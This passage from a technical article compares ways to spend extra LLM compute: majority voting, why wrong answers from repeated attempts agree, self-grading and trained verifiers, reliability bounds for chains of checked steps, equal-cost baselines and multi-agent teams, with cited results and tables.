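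Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is to have the model look further ahead when its answers disagree. The program first asks for each move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. Otherwise it asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current board and the previous one, discards any response that contradicts the moves already made, and votes on the current move with a margin of 3. With this method, o4-mini finished 56% of runs at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13.

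This works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. The newer GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when a call started there, and every time when the call started two moves earlier and continued through it. Combining responses from different starting points was the part of the method that helped most. The method uses 5.6 million tokens per solution at n = 12, against 1.3 million for plain voting. It also relies on disagreement among attempts to find the hard steps, but at n = 17, GPT-5.2's 17 attempts at a step agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of attempts to 70.

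### When wrong answers agree

Agreement between attempts is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly attempts agree when the most common answer is wrong, using public data in which GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions answered each question 50 times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong in 234 of 450 sets of attempts. By their figures, about 87% of the attempts in those sets, on average, agreed on the wrong answer. For the smallest version, the share was about 73%.

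They then tested how much of this agreement comes from a preference for one particular wrong answer. For each question, they measured that preference in some sets of attempts, simulated independent votes with the same preference, and compared the result with the other sets. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where answers are open-ended. When they sampled five open models under one fixed protocol, it reproduced practically all of the agreement on both tests.

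The attempts agree because each separately tends toward the same wrong answer, and making more of them only measures that tendency more precisely. Zhang and colleagues still find agreement somewhat informative, since right answers get more votes on average. They describe it as graded evidence and warn against treating it as certification. The remaining agreement in the GPT-4.1 data is harder to interpret because the sets came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompt.

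### One model many times, or many models once

All of this concerns repeated answers from one model, and the evidence on voting across different models is separate. Repeated sampling can at best recover the model's most common answer. A vote across models can correct that answer if the other models usually give a different one, but it counts answers from weak and strong models equally.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

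In the benchmark by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so it helped compared with picking a model at random. Their conclusion that voting does not help holds for someone who already knows which model is best. The models averaged about 75% accuracy, and independent voters with that average would have reached about 98%. The benchmark does not include a vote among only the four or five best models, which a sensible designer would try.

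The result is awkward for systems that rely on different models to make different mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a product design from the vendor Lyzr in which a vote among five models, each with a 5% error rate, is calculated to reduce the error rate to about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the models that are wrong rarely all choose the same wrong answer, at most one time in three for a question with four options. The 87% in the legal benchmark is far above that limit, although it is a different kind of average, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

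Other tests suggest the legal result is no exception. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families, working as judges, were worth about two independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Checkers Jumping is a counterexample, since its hard steps differed a lot from model to model. Mixing models may work better for slips in carrying out instructions than for shared gaps in knowledge.

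### Rewording the prompt and other remedies

If a particular wording leads the model to a particular mistake, rewording the prompt for each attempt should produce different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest this for MAKER but did not need it. Yu and colleagues tried it on 12 benchmarks with five models, replacing eight attempts at one prompt with one attempt at each of eight prompts. The correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. This added only about 0.3 equivalent votes, and accuracy changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

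Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, got a similar result on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With eight attempts per problem at temperature 1, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with individual runs ranging from 34 to 42. Three mixtures of differently worded strategies scored 40, 40 and 38. Most of the alternative strategies did worse than the original prompt when used alone, so mixing them in lowered the average accuracy of the votes. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same number of attempts, had a far larger effect than changing the prompts, lowering the score to 31.0.

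Nitarach attributes the failure to a negative correlation between attempts at the same problem, but that correlation is an artifact of the estimate. The estimate compares the votes on one problem with the success rate calculated from those same votes, which always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whatever the model did. The scores themselves are unaffected. The data from Zhang and colleagues offer a better explanation. The 53 people wrote their own prompts, yet the wrong answers that some of them got predicted most of the agreement on wrong answers that others got on GPQA-Diamond. The attraction to particular wrong answers seems to come mostly from the question and the model, and rewording the prompt does not remove it.

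Changing what the model has to do is more promising than changing how the prompt asks for it. The designer can number identical items, start a call a little earlier, or use ordinary code for a step the model keeps getting wrong. All of these require knowing which steps are hard, so a pilot should record the success rate of each kind of step separately. For steps with known answers, even ten attempts at each will reveal the ones that fail more than half the time, which an average over all steps would hide.

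A pilot can also save money. Yu and colleagues take four attempts at each question in a test set with known answers, work out c, and set the number of attempts to roughly 2/c². For the Qwen model on GSM8K, this gave six attempts, which scored 81.6%, compared with 81.9% for 32 attempts.

When the right answer is in the minority, the pipeline needs some way of choosing other than counting votes. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b found the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45 of the 50, roughly six more than it solved on average by voting over eight attempts. Some of that difference comes from the larger number of attempts, but Nitarach also points to cases in which the right answer was among the eight and received fewer votes than a wrong one.

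## Scoring attempts: programs, models and vote counts

On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b often found the right answer in some attempts, but the vote selected a different one. A pipeline that keeps the best attempt instead of the most common answer needs a score for each attempt, and the quality of those scores limits how much extra attempts can help.

### Four kinds of score

| Score | Example | When it is available |
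|---|---|---|
| A program checks the attempt against the problem | Sorting digits | When rules define a correct answer |
| A program compares the attempt with the known answer | Counting country names | Only on test questions |
| A model grades the attempt | Merging non-disclosure agreements | On almost any task, for the price of more calls |
| A program counts identical answers | Self-consistency, MAKER | When answers are easy to match and only one is right |

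The sorting score works on new inputs because every wrong list breaks a rule that a program can test. A program can also check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and a timetable by looking for clashes. Tests for computer code are a weaker check, since code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out.

The keyword-counting score looks similar but requires the correct counts. A program adds up the differences between the model's count and the correct count for each country. If a passage mentions Peru three times and Chile twice, and the model reports three and one, the score is 1. Besta and colleagues' results for this task therefore show what keep-best achieves with a perfect score. Such scores are still useful in a pilot, because they measure how often each step succeeds and how often some other score picks the wrong attempt.

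When the model grades its own drafts of a merged agreement, it rates redundancy from 0 (at least half the text is redundant) to 10 (none is), and retention from 0 (nothing kept) to 10 (everything kept). The program combines the average ratings with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower rating than to the higher one. A draft with 8 for redundancy and 4 for retention scores 5.3, compared with 6 for an ordinary average, and a draft that retains nothing scores 0 however concise it is. Averaging three ratings reduces random variation, but if the model tends to overlook a missing clause, it will probably overlook it all three times.

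Counting identical answers adds no calls, but it can fail when several different answers are correct, because the correct answers split the vote. Suppose the question is which factor a drug study should control for, and controlling for either age or severity of illness would remove the bias. Three attempts that choose age and three that choose severity can lose to four that choose the same wrong factor. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tests a program that checks each answer against a diagram of causes and effects, and compares it with model graders that receive the same diagram. A grader with 12 billion parameters gave its top score to 78% of the answers, so it hardly distinguished between them. A grader with 72 billion parameters wrote detailed critiques, but the answers it selected were no more accurate than the most common ones. The program takes milliseconds per answer,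 while each grader needs a model call.

### Keeping results that pass a check

A check is most valuable when a task has several parts, because the pipeline can keep the parts that pass and retry only the rest. Suppose a task has two parts, a model solves each half the time, and it gets four tries. If every try covers the whole task, both parts must be right in the same response, which happens a quarter of the time:

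1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ = 68%

If the model makes four tries at each part separately, each part has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer, and the chance for both is

(1 − 0.5⁴)² = 88%

Trying each part separately does better because a correct answer to the first part from one try can be combined with a correct answer to the second from another. The gap widens quickly with more parts. With ten such parts, four attempts at the whole task succeed 0.4% of the time, while four tries at each part solve the whole task 52% of the time. The calculation assumes that successes are independent, that a part is equally hard whether attempted alone or with the others, and that there is a way to recognise a correct answer to each part.

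Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out what happens when the last assumption fails. In their procedure, the model attempts a step and a check accepts or rejects the result. The program keeps the first result that passes and moves on. If every attempt up to a cap fails the check, the whole run stops. For a task of N steps, the chance that every kept result is correct is at least

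[(1 − ρᴿ) × (1 − α)]ᴺ

Here R is the maximum number of attempts per step, ρ is an upper limit on the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α, the accepted-state error, is an upper limit on the share of accepted results that are wrong. Both limits must hold at every step that the model starts from a correct position.

Raising the cap R shrinks ρᴿ but leaves α unchanged. Suppose 45% of attempts at a step are right and pass the check, 5% are wrong and pass, and the other 50% are rejected. One in ten accepted results is then wrong, whether it came from the first attempt or the twelfth.

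| Cap on attempts | Keeps a right result | Keeps a wrong result | Stops with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.02% |

With more attempts, some runs that would have stopped finish instead, but a tenth of those are wrong. To raise accuracy above 90%, the designer has to improve the check or the quality of the attempts.

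Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, a cap of 12 attempts per step and a check that rejects half of all attempts. If at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, the bound is more than 95.6%. The cap allows up to 1,200 attempts, but a step that passes half the time needs fewer than two on average, so the expected total is under 200. If one accepted result in 100 were wrong, the bound would be 36%, and unlimited retries would raise it only to 37%. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, no more than about one accepted result in 1,950 may be wrong.

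A stricter check lowers α, but it usually rejects more correct results too, so the pipeline needs more attempts. Suppose a single check passes a correct result 90% of the time and is repeated 20 times. If all 20 checks must pass, only 12% of correct results get through, while a majority rule lets nearly all of them through. This is why Liu and colleagues find that unanimous checking can require very many model calls on long tasks and majority checking does not. Their result depends on the errors of repeated checks being independent, which the evidence on voting gives good reason to doubt.

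Their experiments did not test the procedure. They gave eight models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, generated up to 16 answers to the first problem, kept some, and continued from those to the second. No program checked individual steps, and the run continued even when the selection rule found no acceptable answer. The main measure counted correct answers to the second problem whether or not the first was right. The experiments therefore did not measure accepted-state error or test a long chain of dependent steps, and they did not establish a saving at equal reliability.

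These results are easy to overinterpret. For example, four models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with no context from the first and 57.2% when the prompt included the first answer. The second problem did not depend on the first, so that answer is very unlikely to have helped. Different instructions in the two prompts may explain the gain.

In the arithmetic experiments, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters got three-digit additions in base 7 right 8% of the time on the first attempt, and solved 98% of them at least once within 32 attempts. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Retries therefore help a lot with the additions but not with these multiplications, because even a perfect check cannot select a correct answer that no attempt produced.

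### Asking the model to judge its own work

When no program can check an answer, the simplest substitute is to have the model that wrote it do the checking. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested whether this is a good use of tokens. It covered seven methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500. Junlin Wang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that repeated sampling often beats more elaborate methods at the same budget, but they gave no confidence intervals.

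Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts. Each model also answered every question 16 times, so that the accuracy of a majority vote could be measured for any number of attempts from 1 to 16. Mirzaei then compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. The table shows how far each method's accuracy was above or below that of the vote.

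| Method | Calls per question | Comparisons | Difference from the vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 6 | −1.5 to +5.7 |
| Plan first, then solve | 1 | 4 | −1.7 to +4.9 |
| Reflexion: judge the answer, retry if it seems wrong | 1 to 10 | 4 | −1.5 to +3.9 |
| Debate: three copies read each other's answers, revise and vote | 9 | 4 | −5.6 to −2.3 |
| Self-Refine: criticise and rewrite, three rounds | 7 | 6 | −6.3 to −3.6 |
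| Forced Reflexion: always reflect and retry, three rounds | 7 | 6 | −10.1 to −4.2 |
| Best of eight: the model picks one of its own attempts | 9 | 6 | −14.1 to −2.4 |

No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons were reliably worse, and two of those remained so after a correction for making 36 comparisons at once. All 18 comparisons in the last three rows, where the model always inspects its own output, were negative. Mirzaei formed that group after seeing some results, so the pattern is a description, not a test. Only four of the methods ran on the 7B model.

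Reflexion did fairly well on the smallest model because the model judged its first answer correct on every question, so the method never retried and amounted to a single chain of thought. On the 3B model, Reflexion stopped after the first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. A pipeline that lets the model decide when to retry should log how often it retries.

A second test rules out nearly every other explanation for the losses. Mirzaei compared the model's pick with the most common answer among the same eight attempts.

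| Model | Benchmark | Model picks | Program counts | Advantage of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

Counting votes beat having a model choose an attempt in every comparison, though at 7B the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was largest for the 3B model, so it did not shrink steadily with model size. Part of the problem was that a small model picked the first attempt on the list about three quarters of the time.

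The gap seems to shrink with model size because larger models agree with the majority more often, rather than because they are better judges. On GSM8K, the model's pick differed from the majority answer on 30 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When they differed and one of the two was right, the model's pick was the right one in 12% to 21% of cases on GSM8K, and in at most a third on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat vote counting. The percentages are rough at 7B because there were so few disagreements.

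The 7B result also depends on the 1,024-token limit on responses, which cut off some long solutions before their final answer and hurt single attempts more than votes. Restricting the comparison to the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method answered moved picking the best of eight from 2.4 points below the vote with the same budget to 2.7 points above it. Those questions are easier, so neither figure is clearly the right one. Counting the tokens a method reads toward its budget would make picking look worse, because the grading call rereads all eight solutions.

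Mirzaei tried one short grading prompt, and a prompt that scores each attempt separately might do better. The benchmarks also suit voting. Self-Refine was designed mostly for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a text in many small ways. Such writing has no majority answer to count, so self-criticism only has to beat a draft chosen at random.

### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model trained to recognise correct solutions. One common type, the process reward model, learns from solutions with a label on every step. It estimates the chance that each step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product of these estimates is the score for the whole solution.

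Mirzaei cites a 2025 result by Fuxiang Zhang, Jiacheng Xu and colleagues in which a verifier trained to judge its own answers beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters, where the untrained model only matched it, which suggests that the training makes the difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared both kinds of grader on attempts from teams of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An untrained grader averaged between 1.1 points below the majority vote and 0.1 above it, and their trained grader averaged about 3.2 points above it. For the trained grader, a program lines up the attempts, finds the step where they diverge, and shows the grader only the shared beginning and the next few steps of each branch. The training examples include correct branches that most attempts did not follow,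 so the grader cannot learn to pick the popular one. Because the method changes both what the grader reads and how it was trained, the whole 3.2-point gain can't be credited to the training.

Other evidence is less favourable. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) drew 12 attempts per problem from Qwen3-235B and used different scores to choose among them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

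| How the program chose | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B grades its own attempts | 93.2 | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| Trained verifier, Qwen 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Trained verifier, Qwen 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| Trained verifier, AceMath 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| Trained verifier, ThinkPRM 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 26.8 |
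| Most common answer among four different models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Perfect score | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

On MATH-500, only one of the four trained verifiers did better than counting votes, and by less than half a point. Two beat counting by a wide margin on AIME 2024, but that competition has only 30 problems, so a 20-point lead is six problems. All four did worse than counting on GPQA-Diamond, which has science questions, while most of these verifiers specialise in mathematics. The second row extends Mirzaei's finding to a much larger model, which was still no better at grading its own attempts than a program that counts votes.

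The vote among four models did best, but Ning Liu compared it with other ways of choosing among one model's attempts, not with the best model in the group. The result therefore need not conflict with the legal benchmark, where such a vote lost to the best single model. Liu acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. The vote also requires access to several strong models, each of which has to solve the problem.

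*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes why trained verifiers disappoint. Verifiers can be overconfident, and they carry over poorly to new subjects. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring steps tends to keep steps that were scored too high by mistake, and a wider search finds more of them. A step can also deserve its high score but be useless, for instance if it correctly restates the problem.

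Their remedy is to use the scores to weight a partly random choice. The generating model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that depends on two estimates, whether the step is correct and whether the solution so far is likely to end well. In the simplest setting, that probability is their product, so a step with estimates of 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for the solution's prospects has a 36% chance of being accepted. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, which happened at about 46% of steps, it draws one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. The program builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their final answers.

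Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method is more accurate on average than plain voting, score-weighted voting or search, and generates fewer tokens. But the token count leaves out the verifiers' computation, and the main verifier has 7 billion parameters, more than any of the three models it guided.

Another option is to limit when a grader can overrule the majority. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, found that a 7B grader with a free choice scored 56.8% on 500 GSM8K questions, against 55.8% for a majority vote. On a separate set of 30 questions, it scored 10 points (three questions) below the vote. When the same grader could overturn the majority only by pointing to supporting evidence in the text, it scored 58.2% on the 500 questions. This fits Mirzaei's finding that an untrained grader loses accuracy mainly when it departs from the majority.

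### Stronger models as graders

The graders so far were small or were grading their own attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) used a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade a weaker one, Qwen3.5-27B, which answered each multiple-choice question about a video eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol then looked at still frames from the video and picked one answer. In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same questions without seeing the attempts.

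| Benchmark | Vote over eight attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol picks one | GPT-5.6 Sol answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.1% | 88.5% | about 87% |
| Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 62.0% | about 54% |
| MLVU-Test | 72.9% | 70.9% | about 60% |
| VRBench | 90.9% | 89.3% | about 85% |

The grader beat the vote on TempCompass and Video-Holmes, lost slightly on VRBench, and was not statistically different from the vote on MLVU-Test. The largest gain was on TempCompass, but a single call to GPT-5.6 Sol without the attempts did almost as well there as the nine-call pipeline. Video-Holmes is stronger evidence for grading because the pipeline beat both the vote and GPT-5.6 Sol alone. However, a grader can give an answer that none of the eight attempts contained, and the usual scoring credits that answer if it is right. Under a stricter rule that credits only answers from the attempts, the gain on Video-Holmes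 was no longer statistically reliable, and the paper does not claim it.

At least one of the eight attempts was right on 78.8% of the Video-Holmes questions, about 20 points above the vote's accuracy. As the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about three of those points. Phi-3.5-V, a weak grader, did 7.1 points worse than the vote, and on another benchmark it chose options by their position in the list.

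A grader's strength relative to the model it grades seems to matter in mathematics too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models find mistakes in solutions to very hard problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best checkers at the time, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 could not find the errors in stronger models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct solutions but only 85% of GPT-5's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Newer models have replaced all three, and none of these studies compares a simple vote count with a current frontier model grading its own attempts at text problems. The evidence therefore best supports using a grader clearly stronger than the model that wrote the attempts, and it is worth first testing whether that stronger model can do the task alone.

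### How accurate a check has to be

The reliability bound for chains shows whether any of these scores is good enough for a long pipeline. Agreement among different models is one of the more accurate checks that need no answer key. In Ning Liu's experiments, when all four models gave the same answer to a MATH-500 problem, which happened on 85% of the problems, that answer was right 99.5% of the time. A pipeline that accepted only unanimous answers would have an accepted-state error of 0.5%. Ten steps of that difficulty would all be right about 95% of the time, and 100 steps about 61%. On GPQA-Diamond, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time, so two steps in a row would both be right 59% of the time.

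MAKER completed a million steps because each step was far easier than a competition problem and a program could also reject malformed positions. Without such a program, a designer can estimate the accepted-state error by running the check on attempts with known answers and counting the wrong ones that pass. Showing that the error rate is as low as one in 1,950 takes several thousand accepted results, so for most tasks a pilot can expose a bad check but cannot show that a check is reliable enough for 100 steps.

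## Is the money better spent on whole attempts?

The money spent on a pipeline's extra attempts, votes and checks could instead pay for more attempts at the whole task. In the original self-consistency experiments, a vote over 40 responses raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A 40-call pipeline that scored 70% with the same model would beat the single call by 13.5 points but still score below the vote over 40 whole attempts, so a comparison with one call cannot separate the benefit of splitting the task from the benefit of making more calls.

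### What makes a comparison fair

An equal-cost comparison gives every method the same model and the same budget per question. Whole attempts are an easy baseline to measure, because a single batch of them can be used to find the accuracy of a vote of any smaller size, as in Mirzaei's test. Plotted against cost, the accuracy of these votes usually rises quickly and then flattens. A pipeline with fixed settings is a single point on the same chart, and if that point lies above the curve, the pipeline is more accurate than voting over whole attempts at the same cost.

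Whether whole attempts are a better use of the money can depend on how cost is measured. In the earlier example with ten documents and Claude Opus 5, one call per document cost 40 cents and took 19 seconds. The table shows how many whole attempts the same budget would buy.

| Budget, set by what the split version used | Attempts at the whole job |
|---|---|
| 10 calls | 10 |
| 40,000 tokens, read and written | 1.8 |
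| 40 cents | 1.3 |
| 19 seconds | 0, since one attempt takes 189 seconds |

Counting calls favors whole attempts here, because ten of them cost $3.10. It can also make whole attempts look worse than they are. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) invented a method that asks for four solutions in every call, so that 15 calls could produce 60. It seemed to beat self-consistency when they counted calls, but never when they counted tokens. They recommend tokens as the general measure. For a paying customer, price is a better measure, since output tokens cost more than input tokens.

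If waiting time is the limit, whole attempts have an advantage over pipelines with dependent steps, since they can all run at once.

Even equal token limits do not guarantee equal token use. When Tran and Kiela gave a single call and multi-call pipelines the same limit on reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning in the single call stopped growing well below the limit, while the pipelines produced more. Someone who relied on the limit instead of counting tokens would credit the pipeline's design with gains that came from extra reasoning.

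Comparisons can also leave out the work spent on prompts. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same maximum budget for automatic prompt tuning. On 50 programming problems, tuning raised the score of a simple chain-of-thought prompt from 20% to 82%. If only the pipeline's prompts are tuned that much, the comparison mostly measures the tuning. In the final test on other programming problems, though, the tuned prompt did no better on average than the bare problem statement, so the tuning had mainly repaired a poor starting prompt.

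### The first broad test

Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with six more elaborate methods, mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They drew 100 random questions from each of five test sets, which covered school and competition math, college-level theorems, common sense, and questions that require several facts. The main budget was 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency used it for 20 attempts. Debate used six copies of the model over three rounds, or 18 calls, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine rounds of self-criticism between them.

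Self-consistency did better than both on four of the five datasets and about as well on the fifth, HotpotQA. Wang and colleagues also added voting to least-to-most prompting and to a method that plans before solving, but these mostly failed to beat self-consistency, though planning first did beat it on HotpotQA. Progressive hints, where each attempt sees earlier answers, did worst of this group.

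In debate, the extra structure can waste money. The first six calls are independent attempts, as in self-consistency, so the two curves coincide up to that point. After that, each copy of the model is given the others' answers, which makes the next answers more alike, and accuracy rises more slowly. Each round also costs more than the last because the model has more text to process.

Tree of Thoughts was the exception, at least on the Game of 24. Wang and colleagues compared it with 100 chain-of-thought attempts per puzzle. The table's last column gives the share of puzzles that each method got right at least once.

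| Model and method | Top answer right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4, 100 whole attempts | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 whole attempts | 4% | 46% |

A program can check whether an expression equals 24, so keep-best would match the last column. By that measure, the tree beat 100 whole attempts on GPT-4 and lost to them on GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tree needs a strong model. It also needs a good way to score partial answers, since GPT-4's share of solved puzzles fell to 4% when a program discarded branches at random.

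The tree was also expensive, at $159.87 for 100 puzzles. Using GPT-3.5 to rate the branches that GPT-4 proposed cut the cost to $33.53 and lowered the share of solved puzzles by only four percentage points, which suggests paying for the strong model only where the pipeline needs it.

With 100 questions per set, a measured accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so many of the smaller gaps could be noise. The models are also several generations old, and for some models and test sets another style of prompt beat plain chain of thought. Unlike the sorting pipeline, none of the methods solved independent parts in parallel and merged them.

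Later work, including Mirzaei's test on small models, has mostly supported this. It has also added an alternative that hardly existed in early 2024, a single call that reasons for longer.

### One long attempt, several short ones, or parts

Tran and Kiela divided a fixed number of reasoning tokens in different ways. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. Here are the average accuracies with 500 reasoning tokens per question:

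| How the 500 tokens were spent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One call with the whole budget | 39.0% |
| Plan, solve the steps in order, merge | 37.6% |
| Plan, solve sub-problems in parallel, merge | 34.2% |
| Several whole attempts, then a model picks one | 31.0% |

The parallel version, a split, solve and merge pipeline without repeated attempts, did worse than the single call on all eight combinations of model and test set. Whole attempts did even worse on all eight. Dividing 500 tokens leaves each call with very little, but Tran and Kiela report that the single call was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the lowest, 100 tokens, where no method produced useful reasoning. The pipelines did worse even though their extra prompts did not count toward the limit, which covered only reasoning tokens.

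These questions suit a single call because each fact depends on the previous one and all the text fits in one prompt. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the context by masking or replacing parts of it, the ranking reversed.

Whole attempts can still beat longer thinking when thinking stops helping. Anchan and Sen compare the error rate that remains however long a single call reasons with the share of cases in which all attempts fail together, however many there are. In their simplest version, that share is the error rate of one attempt multiplied by the correlation between attempts. If short attempts fail 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, they all fail together in 6% of cases. If longer thinking never gets the error rate below 10%, enough short attempts will eventually do better, provided something can recognize a right answer among them.

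Leins and colleagues tested newer open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Unlike Tran and Kiela, they let each method use as many tokens as it normally would and asked whether the gain seemed worth the tokens used. The scores are averages over five models, with 200 problems per benchmark.

| Method | Programming contests | Chess puzzles | Math contests | Tokens, compared with one call |
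|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought call | 61.5% | 31.0% | 87.9% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 66.1% | 30.7% | 89.8% | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Best of three attempts, picked by the model | 65.7% | 33.0% | 90.5% | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Debate | 63.7% | 31.9% | 89.1% | 3.0 to 3.4 |

The largest average gain was 4.6 points for twice the tokens, but results varied widely between models. On the programming problems, picking the best of three raised GLM 4.7 Flash's score by 18 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 4. Harder problems did not benefit more than easy ones. The study doesn't test a majority vote with the same budget or any method that splits the task, so it mainly gives a sense of how much extra calls help models from 2026.

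### Teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first released in December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested agents on tasks such as web research and fixing software. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated. In the fourth, there was a lead agent and also some direct discussion between agents. Every setup had the same tools, prompts and budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. The percentages in the last two columns are relative to the single agent's score.

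| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
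| PlanCraft (Minecraft planning) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Overall, teams scored 0.3% lower on average than single agents. The financial questions have parts that agents can research at the same time. One agent read the regulatory news, another read the company's filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn didn't cover them broadly enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

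Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict scores, and concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is uncertain because it comes from a term in the formula that lost statistical significance under their stricter checks. Those checks still supported the unsurprising finding that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher. The 45% rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but those scores rest on 20 tasks each and are uncertain by about 20 points. The whole formula explained 37% of the variation in scores, and a version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

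The matched budget seems to leave out some of what a customer would pay for. Single agents and teams with a lead agent both succeeded on about 46% of tasks, but the teams had less than a third as many successes per token, so they probably used about three times as many tokens in total. The experiments also did not include self-consistency. The team of separate agents comes closest, but it has no step that votes or picks the best output. So although the teams beat one agent on financial questions, it is unclear whether they would beat several complete attempts by single agents at the same price.

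### What Anthropic's research system costs

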